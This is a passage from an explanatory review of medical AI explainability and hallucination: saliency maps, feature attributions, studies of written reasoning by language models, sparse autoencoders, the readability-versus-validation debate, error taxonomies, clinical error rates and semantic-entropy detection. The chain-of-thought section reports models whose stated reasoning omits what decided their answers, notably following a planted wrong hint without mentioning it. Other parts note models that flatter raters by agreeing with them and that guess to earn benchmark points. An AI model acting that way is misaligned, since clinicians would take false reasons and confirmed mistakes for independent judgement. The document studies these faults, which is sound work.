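Here x is the image and S is the score for a label such as "collapsed lung". For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The method has a weakness called saturation. Once the score is close to its maximum, changing one pixel slightly makes almost no difference, even if the pixel belongs to the shadow that decided the matter. A method called integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, turns it gradually into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way:

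E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, takes the gradient at the network's last filtering layer instead of at the pixels, so its heatmap is coarse. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and produces much sharper heatmaps.

For risk models, the equivalent is a feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Suppose a sepsis model predicts a risk of 2% without a patient's lactate or heart rate, 10% with her high lactate alone, 6% with her fast heart rate alone and 30% with both. If lactate comes first, it adds 8 points and heart rate then adds 20. If heart rate comes first, it adds 4 points and lactate then adds 24. SHAP averages over the two orders, so lactate gets 16 points and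 heart rate gets 12, which add up to the rise from 2% to 30%. Another method, LIME, varies one patient's inputs many times and fits a small linear model to the resulting predictions.

Both methods have to run the model on altered patient records. Some of these will have combinations of values that no real patient has, and the model's outputs for them may mean little. Even an exact attribution describes only the model. For the pneumonia network, a faithful attribution would show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. That could have alerted a doctor who checked a patient with asthma and found the result odd. Post hoc methods can therefore expose this type of error, but only one case at a time and only if they are faithful.

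### Testing whether the maps are faithful

One way to test faithfulness is to destroy what a model has learned and see whether its explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with networks that classify photographs, clothing and handwritten digits. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until all were replaced. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network is no more accurate than chance on new images, because the labels it learned were unrelated to the pictures.

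When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so those methods passed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. Integrated gradients fell in between. The plus and minus signs in its maps were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. They also ran a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. So a radiologist who sees the border of the heart neatly traced may be looking at a property of the X-ray and learning nothing about the network.

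*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much these tests prove, having found that their results depend on the task. The researchers made images containing two objects and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network, so its earlier failure doesn't show that it is always uninformative. Passing the tests doesn't establish faithfulness either, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent what determined the output.

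In the main medical test, published in 2022, Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues used seven saliency methods to locate ten conditions on chest X-rays. All seven consistently did worse than radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. This matters because clinicians are supposed to use the maps these methods produce to see whether the AI focused on the relevant part of the image, as Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* explains.

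A map may agree poorly with radiologists' markings because it misidentifies the pixels the network used, or because it accurately shows that the network used the wrong ones, such as the pixels of a drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Comparing the map with the markings cannot distinguish between these causes, but in either case a clinician could not use the map to confirm a diagnosis.

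Good agreement is ambiguous too. In the developers' own evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a recent chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated them 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. In 95% of the maps, the highlighted area at least partly matched the area clinicians expected. All 100 maps came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the review could not show whether the maps would help clinicians notice a wrong answer. Even a faithful map shows only where the network found evidence, not what that evidence was. A bright patch over the heart could reflect the heart's size, fluid around it or a pacemaker wire.

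### Written reasoning by language models

Language models can give reasons in words, which seems to fill that gap. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the written steps can influence the answer. But the question alone may determine the answer, in which case the steps have no effect on it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They edited the questions in ways a doctor would notice, for example by negating a symptom, swapping "acute" and "chronic" or changing a child's age to an old person's. Then they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9%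 of cases. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not necessarily a mistake. But the reasoning usually showed no sign of the new facts. A model might have considered them without mentioning them, so Xu and colleagues ran two tests that don't depend on what the text mentions. Deleting, altering or reordering reasoning steps did not change the median model's accuracy. In nine models, asking for reasoning before the answer produced no better results than asking for the answer alone.

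Xu and colleagues call the reasoning decorative, meaning that it did not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove the answer. The result may not extend to harder problems or stronger systems, because the 11 models are small, with 14 billion weights or fewer, and the questions came from public exam-style sets. The models may have seen these questions in training, and a model that has memorised an answer does not need to reason. When Bedi and colleagues removed the expected answer from exam questions, the models trained to reason at length handled the change best.

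*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 licensing-exam questions. For each reasoning step, the model had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out the quoted parts one at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weak evidence that the stated reasoning did not determine the answers, because a case description often contains several clues that point to the same diagnosis.

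Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But the correction rate is based on very few questions, since ChatGPT initially got only eight wrong, and the difference for the other two models could be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points when evidence was missing, as expected if the models use the evidence.

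Their test with hints is stronger. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint in its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

The hint clearly changed the answers, so an explanation that gives medical reasons but omits the hint leaves out what decided the answer. Following the hint can be reasonable, because a user who states the answer might know it. In a clinic, the hint might be a colleague's provisional diagnosis in a referral letter. A model could adopt that diagnosis, justify it with textbook reasons and leave the clinician believing she had an independent second opinion. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently.

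Experiments that edit a model's reasoning can also overstate how much that reasoning affects the answer. The answer may change after an edit because it depends on the reasoning, or because the model defers to any text it receives. According to *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), earlier experiments did not control for this deference, which is a particular problem in medical models that read images together with text.

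The medical studies support the conclusion that a clinician cannot assume a model's written reasoning records how it reached its answer. This is narrower than the sweeping claim in the title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). The reasoning can still be useful as an argument. If it includes the claim that nitrofurantoin needs working kidneys, the clinician can look that up, whether or not the claim influenced the model's answer.

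### Features inside the model

Some researchers ignore what a model writes and examine the numbers that it computes. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few entries in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i × d_i

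In this formula, x is the model's list, b is a constant, each d_i is a dictionary entry called a feature, and f_i is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the f_i are zero. Researchers name a feature, for example "kidney disease", by looking at which texts activate it.

*PSF-Med* (2026) used this method to investigate why MedGemma, a medical model from Google that reads images and text, changes some answers when someone rewords the question. The dictionary had about 16,000 features, with roughly 77 active at a time, and captured all but 0.54% of the variation in the model's numbers. The researchers chose the layer that best predicted which answers would change.

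Accurate reconstruction and good prediction don't show that a feature causes the changes or that its name is right. To establish the cause, researchers have to switch the feature off and see whether the answer changes back. The dictionary used for MedGemma also came from the general-purpose model that MedGemma is built on, so it may miss medical distinctions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for domain-specific dictionaries, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) extends the technique to models of patients' measurements over time.

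In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in assumptions, goals and experimental settings make it hard to conclude how well sparse autoencoders work. They ask separately whether people can understand the features, whether the features reflect the model's actual mechanism, and whether they are useful in practice. For now, the technique is better suited to a developer looking for a recurring fault than to a clinician who has a few minutes to decide about one patient.

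### The case for relying on validation

If current explanations are this weak, medicine could stop asking for them and demand proof of reliability instead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, take this view of decisions about individual patients. Together with a broader philosophical argument about medical knowledge, their case runs as follows:

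1. Decision support exists to improve results for patients, so its accuracy at a given task matters more than whether anyone can follow its workings.
2. Medicine often establishes that something works before it knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood.
3. Convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted it.
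4. A readable risk model shows associations between inputs and outcomes. It does not show causes, and a doctor who reads it as if it did may intervene in the wrong place.
5. The explanations available for unreadable models are not dependable enough to justify a decision about one patient.
6. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it therefore leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests, without a proven benefit in return.

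The conclusion is that hospitals and regulators should require rigorous testing of a system for a specified task, confine its use to that task and keep checking it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) note in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that some writers have even called prioritizing interpretability a "lethal prejudice".

### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, started from the same distrust of post hoc explanations in 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion:

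1. A post hoc explanation approximates an unreadable model. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equally accurate readable model, and nobody would need the original.
2. The explanation is therefore wrong for some patients, and the user can't tell which ones. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten.
3. Where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age, diagnoses and blood tests, a carefully built readable model is usually about as accurate as an unreadable one.
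4. Experts can find and correct errors in a readable model, including errors that come from the data.
5. Developers should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions, and anyone who wants to use an unreadable one should first show that no readable model performs as well.

Rudin and colleagues complain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that reviews of the field routinely fail to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. The distinction matters because evidence against black-box explanations such as heat maps is not evidence against interpretable models. Lawyers and ethicists have also warned about post hoc explanations. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a 2021 article in which Babic and colleagues say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model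 better.

### How the two sides answer each other

The main factual disagreement is whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. It did not in the pneumonia study, and in the readmission study the readable model's AUROC of 0.783 was practically equal to the best unreadable model's 0.784. These results support Rudin's position for risk scores built from patient records. They provide little evidence about scans or free text, where the inputs are pixels and words that mean nothing on their own. No readable model answers open-ended clinical questions as well as a large language model, so requiring readability there would mean doing without large language models.

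Defenders of validation have a good reply to the asthma story. The neural network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and the mistake was to use those predictions to decide who should get that care. Correcting the asthma weight does not solve the problem, because every patient's outcome in the data reflects treatment that the model does not take into account. Someone inspecting the model will notice only the distortions that seem surprising. Defenders of validation would therefore test a system on the exact decision that it will inform.

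But the researchers recognised the mismatch because someone read the rule. The next step was to be a clinical trial, which might also have revealed the error, but only after asthmatic patients had gone home and some had died.

The same reasoning applies to failures that validation misses. Suppose a model is wrong about every patient with a condition that affects one person in 500. A validation study of 5,000 patients would include about ten of them, and ten errors would lower the accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which would probably go unnoticed. Analysing these patients separately would reveal the failure, but only if someone had defined the group beforehand. In a readable model, people can see the faulty term even if no patient in the study has the condition. Experiments are needed to show whether clinicians do notice such faults and how explanations change their decisions.

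The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it first seems. Regulators accept a drug with an unknown mechanism because trials have measured what it does to patients. Lunde found that hardly any AI devices have been evaluated this way, so the comparison does not justify trusting most medical AI. A drug is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a risk model's performance can vary widely between sites, as the Epic Sepsis Model's did. Knowing which inputs a model relies on helps a hospital predict whether it will work there. For example, anyone who could see that the first version of the Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input had reason to doubt its early warnings.

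Another argument for validation is that doctors are opaque too. They often cannot say exactly what led to a judgement, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones. It is fair to object that software should not be held to a standard no clinician meets. However, colleagues can question a doctor, and patients can hold the doctor responsible. A widely sold model also repeats the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes.

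Hatherley and colleagues focus on the people who use the model. A system improves care only through what clinicians and patients do with its output, so a slightly less accurate system that they use correctly may help more people than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. Whether it does depends on how people behave, which accuracy figures don't measure. Patients' needs may also differ from clinicians'. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. The woman on warfarin, for example, has little use for a list of model weights, but she may well want to know her alternatives and what would happen if the recommendation were wrong.

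Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a way to choose between these positions case by case. They consider explanation unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when the problem has been studied and the system tested in real use enough for people to trust it. Explanation is necessary when nobody can specify in advance everything the system must get right. By these criteria, a program that measures bone length on an X-ray could be used without explanation. A model used to decide which pneumonia patients can go home needs to be interpretable, and since interpretable models do that job about as well, there is little reason to accept one that isn't.

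Treatment advice from a language model is the hardest case. Its requirements are too open-ended to test completely, no interpretable model can replace the language model, and the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Clinicians therefore have to rely on evidence they can check, which is also a condition for exempting some software from device rules under US law. With links to the drug's label and the patient's kidney test, a clinician can confirm or reject a recommendation even if the model's explanation doesn't reflect how it reached that recommendation. This works only if the cited sources exist, support the claim and cover the facts that matter for the patient.

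## What counts as a medical hallucination and how often it happens

A hallucination is content from a language model that is false or that its source material does not support. For example, a model may cite a guideline that does not exist, or report a test result that nobody entered in the patient's chart. A clinician needs to check published guidelines to find the first error and the patient's chart to find the second.

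### False medicine and unsupported records

Some hallucinations contradict medical knowledge, such as a statement that nitrofurantoin works well in patients with failing kidneys. A clinician can catch that mistake by checking a drug reference. Other hallucinations are not supported by the patient's record. For example, a summary of the visit by the woman on warfarin might include "no history of bleeding" although nobody asked her about bleeding. That error can't be found with a textbook, so someone has to check the chart or a recording of the consultation.

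One fault can occur without the other. If the woman has no history of bleeding, the sentence is true but still unsupported. A summary can also accurately copy a wrong dose from the chart. The dose is then supported but false, and a reviewer who checks the summary only against the chart will miss the error.

Researchers define medical hallucination differently. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, which includes almost every bad answer. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines notes that a model wrote from consultation transcripts, and counts any sentence that the transcript did not support. If the transcript doesn't mention bleeding, "no history of bleeding" is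 a hallucination under the second definition even if it is true, but it might not be under the first.

### Two taxonomies

Asgari and colleagues sort hallucinations into four types. The examples in this table are invented, and the counts come from the 191 hallucinated sentences they found.

| Type | What the model does | Example for the woman on warfarin | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds information that is not in the transcript | "Will return in one week", when nobody arranged this | 82 |
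| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | "Takes no blood thinners" | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes unrelated topics | Lists warfarin as a treatment for her infection | 33 |
| Causality | Gives a cause that the transcript does not support | "Infection due to low fluid intake" | 20 |

They separately count omissions, which are relevant details in the transcript that the note leaves out. Either kind of error is "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

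Kim and colleagues cover a wider range of tasks, including answering questions, interpreting scans and reporting research. They describe twelve types of hallucination in five clusters: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. Their scheme covers a treatment that is medically wrong but matches what the doctor said in the consultation, an error that a comparison with the transcript would miss.

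Some of the twelve types in Kim and colleagues' wider scheme overlap. In one example, a model recommends amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. Kim and colleagues classify this as an "input-conflicting" hallucination, but it also fits their "decision-making" type, which covers inappropriate treatment plans, so two careful reviewers could classify the same error differently. Asgari and colleagues' four types are better suited to measuring how often hallucinations happen, because reviewers check every sentence against one document. The twelve types are more useful as a list of things to test before a hospital adopts a system.

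### Hard cases for the definition

If a model's summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, the error is an omission, because the model has not generated anything false. It would be a hallucination if the summary said "no known allergies". Either error could lead the next doctor to prescribe amoxicillin, so a hospital that tracks only hallucinations would miss an equally harmful type of error.

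Answers based on outdated guidelines are harder to classify. If a model presents withdrawn advice as current, the claim is false, and Kim and colleagues count it as a hallucination. But if a search tool supplied the old guideline and the model summarised it correctly, the answer is grounded in its source, and the developer needs to fix the document collection rather than the model.

Clinicians' abbreviations cause errors that look like simple misreadings. In a Kenyan clinic, a model expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". Although the letters were in the record, nothing there supports the expansion, so the error counts as a hallucination. A reader who saw only the expanded version would have no reason to suspect an abbreviation.

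A true statement in a medical note can still be a hallucination if nothing supports it. If a model writes that a patient's blood pressure was 120/80 when nobody measured it, the figure might be right, but it is a hallucination because readers will take it for a measurement. This standard would be too strict for general questions. A model that correctly names the usual dose of a drug has not hallucinated just because it gave no reference, unless the task was to answer from documents the user supplied.

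Finally, a model can draw a false conclusion from true statements. It might correctly write that warfarin interacts with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, that nitrofurantoin interacts with it much less, and that nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections. If it then concludes that nitrofurantoin is the best choice for the woman with failing kidneys, that false conclusion meets the definition of a hallucination. A reviewer who checked each fact separately would find no error. But if every faulty inference counts, "hallucination" comes close to meaning any wrong answer, so some research teams assess such cases under a separate question about safety.

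### Why language models hallucinate

Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text, a stage known as pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this stage leads to errors even if all the training text is true. Their proof compares generating statements with the apparently easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A pretrained model can do the sorting too, by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The two error rates are linked:

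generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible but wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is also small, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false ones.

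A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. For arbitrary facts like this, the bound implies an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of medicine is more regular, and some facts, such as the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim, appear in many texts. But the number of patients in an obscure trial is about as arbitrary as a birthday.

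Further training could teach the model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a dose. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that guesses.

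They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average, so the model does better by abstaining. The right threshold for answering, like the threshold for a sepsis alarm, depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

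Human feedback may add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model that has learned to agree could confirm a doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

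Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Both claims can be true, because the proof counts any departure from the correct output as a failure, while Kalai and colleagues do not count abstention as an error. For a hospital, it is more useful to know how many answers a system must withhold to reach an acceptable error rate.

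Better scoring would not remove every cause of hallucination. Kim and colleagues also point to misspellings and ambiguous abbreviations in medical records, training text that predates current guidelines, and rare diseases that the training data barely cover. The model that misread "FGC" may not have been uncertain, so rewarding it for expressing uncertainty might have made no difference.

### How often leading models guess

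The latest models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not to half of all questions.

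In late October 2026, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Such large gaps between leading models suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess, as we would expect from the argument about scoring.

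A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Those figures imply that it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. Whether a clinician is better off with this model or one that knows less but abstains more depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

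Health is one of the test's six subject areas, alongside law, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a group that combines science, engineering and mathematics. The questions measure recall of facts, so the results do not show how often a model would misreport a patient's chart.

### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues measured the errors AI makes when writing notes from medical consultations, a task hospitals already give it. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote a total of 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

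Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The major ones appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that lists next steps for colleagues and patients. Each note had about 29 sentences, so there was on average one major hallucination for roughly every five notes.

The doctors also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and they rated 286 of these omissions (17%) as major. There were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, although Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. A hallucination rate alone would therefore have left out most of the errors that could change a patient's care.

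The number of hallucinations also varied widely between experiments. In one, the model had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. It produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. Another experiment, with carefully revised instructions, produced three. Both used the same model, so the 1.47% average reflects the particular mix of prompts tested and is not a fixed property of GPT-4. In another of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes, and they hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

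Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of human note-takers. The evidence is limited because the best results come from only 25 mock consultations and the published human error rates come from another study. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which used some of the tested prompts in its product.

### The review of 1,469 records in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined real visits to 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Unlike mock consultations, real visits can show what happens when a clinician reads the output and treats a patient. Penda Health, a private company, runs the clinics, and most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians.

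The clinics had added an "AI Consult" button to their record software. When a clinician pressed it, the software sent the visit notes, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o. The model returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the clinician could use or ignore. Nobody had adapted the model to Kenya or given it local guidelines. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

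Agweyu and colleagues recruited Kenyan doctors to review a random sample of 1,469 of these visits. The doctors compared the clinician's first notes, the model's response and the final record. One doctor reviewed most of the records, and a second independently reviewed a tenth of them.

Hallucinations, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, appeared in 50 visits (3.4%). Fourteen involved drug names or abbreviations, such as "FGC". Eight contradicted the notes. In one, the model reported no signs of dehydration although the clinician had recorded nothing about hydration. In another eight, the model misread a measurement. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The remaining 20 could not be classified because the reviewers' comments did not explain the problem well enough.

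The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations more than twice as often, in 115 visits (7.8%), and rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was inappropriate drugs (54 cases), and in 37 cases the response left out a critical alternative diagnosis. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so it reached the final record in 67. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

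The two rates differ because they measure different things. A hallucination is false or unsupported content, whether or not it could hurt anyone, and misreading "FGC" may not affect treatment. Advice can also be harmful without containing a false statement, as when the model leaves out a pregnancy test for a woman with abdominal pain. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many responses had both problems. But even if all 50 hallucinations had occurred in harmful responses, a perfect hallucination detector would have missed the other 65 harmful responses, which is more than half of them.

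The tool also prevented some errors. The clinicians' first notes raised safety concerns in 547 visits (37%), and the model's advice helped remove the risk in 67 of those and reduce it in 51. But in another 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice.

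That contrast may exaggerate how readily clinicians accept bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. If that treatment appears in the final record, the clinician may have just kept to the original plan. Many of the ratings also depended on judgement, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The review had no comparison group of visits without AI, so it could not establish whether patients were better off. A later randomised trial was designed to test that.

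### Comparing the rates

Comparing these figures does not establish that one system is safer than another, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Task | Model | What the rate counts | Rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes from mock consultations | GPT-4 | Sentences that the transcript does not support | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences | 44% major |
| Advising clinicians on real patients | GPT-4o | Responses with fabricated or inaccurate content | 3.4% of 1,469 visits | Not graded |
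| Answering factual questions in six fields | Leading models of late 2026 | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 4% to 59% | Not graded |

The note-writing system's published hallucination rate is less than half the Kenyan system's, but its rate is higher when counted by document. The 450 notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences, an average of 42 per 100 notes, whereas 3.4 of every 100 Kenyan responses contained a hallucination. Some notes probably had several hallucinated sentences, but the gap is still large.

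That doesn't make the Kenyan system safer either. Doctors in the note-writing study checked every sentence against a transcript and flagged anything unsupported. The Kenyan reviewers judged each response as a whole, as part of a long questionnaire, and looked for fabricated or inaccurate content, so they may not have flagged unsupported details that the other study would have counted. The tasks also differ, since a note should contain only what was said, while advice is supposed to add something new.

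A hospital choosing between two products would need to run both on the same cases, give reviewers the same instructions, and count errors in the same unit. It would also need to know how many serious errors each product made, including omissions.

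## How hallucination detectors work

A hallucination detector scores or flags outputs likely to contain hallucinations. In the note-writing and Kenyan studies, doctors found the errors by reading the output themselves, which a busy clinic cannot do for every answer. A detector automates this check. Some detectors compare repeated answers to the same question, and some use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Others use numbers from inside the model, or compare each claim with a patient's record or a guideline.

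Most studies report an AUROC, which here measures how well a detector's risk scores rank wrong answers above right ones.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

When a model has learned a fact well, it usually gives the same answer every time, whereas a guess tends to change from one run to the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was repeatedly asked the same question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations".

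Software can't find this kind of disagreement by comparing words, because "Give cefalexin" and "Cefalexin is the best option" differ in wording but not in advice. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers disagree. Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a hallucination detector that works in four steps:

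1. The software asks the model the same question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A second language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The share of answers in each group serves as an estimate of how probable that meaning is.
4. The software calculates the entropy of those shares.

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

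Here P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, and the result is measured in nats. Suppose the software collects ten answers to the question of which antibiotic to give the woman on warfarin whose kidneys are failing. Six are cefalexin, three are nitrofurantoin and one is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

SE = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten different recommendations would give an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, while ten identical ones would give 0, even if all ten were for nitrofurantoin, which is wrong for her. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

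A model can score 0 and still be inconsistent. If it recommends a dangerous drug in 5% of runs, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the drug will not appear in any of ten runs.

The score also depends on how the second model groups the answers. "Give cefalexin 500 mg twice a day" implies "Give cefalexin", but not the reverse, so a strict comparison puts them in different groups. If the six cefalexin answers split into two groups of three because of their doses, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.31 nats. The higher score is useful here because the dose matters for this patient, but in other cases the extra detail is irrelevant. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, where the method wrongly reported uncertainty because some answers gave the full date and others only the year.

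Researchers tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, including BioASQ, which covers the life sciences. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights answered the questions without any source text. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. The AUROC was 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. One BioASQ question asked what a protein called STARD10 does. The model described several unrelated functions across its answers, and its main answer was wrong, so the high entropy correctly flagged an error.

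Longer texts need an extra step, because two good paragraphs about the same patient may cover different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then collected new answers to each question and measured how much those answers disagreed. On 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

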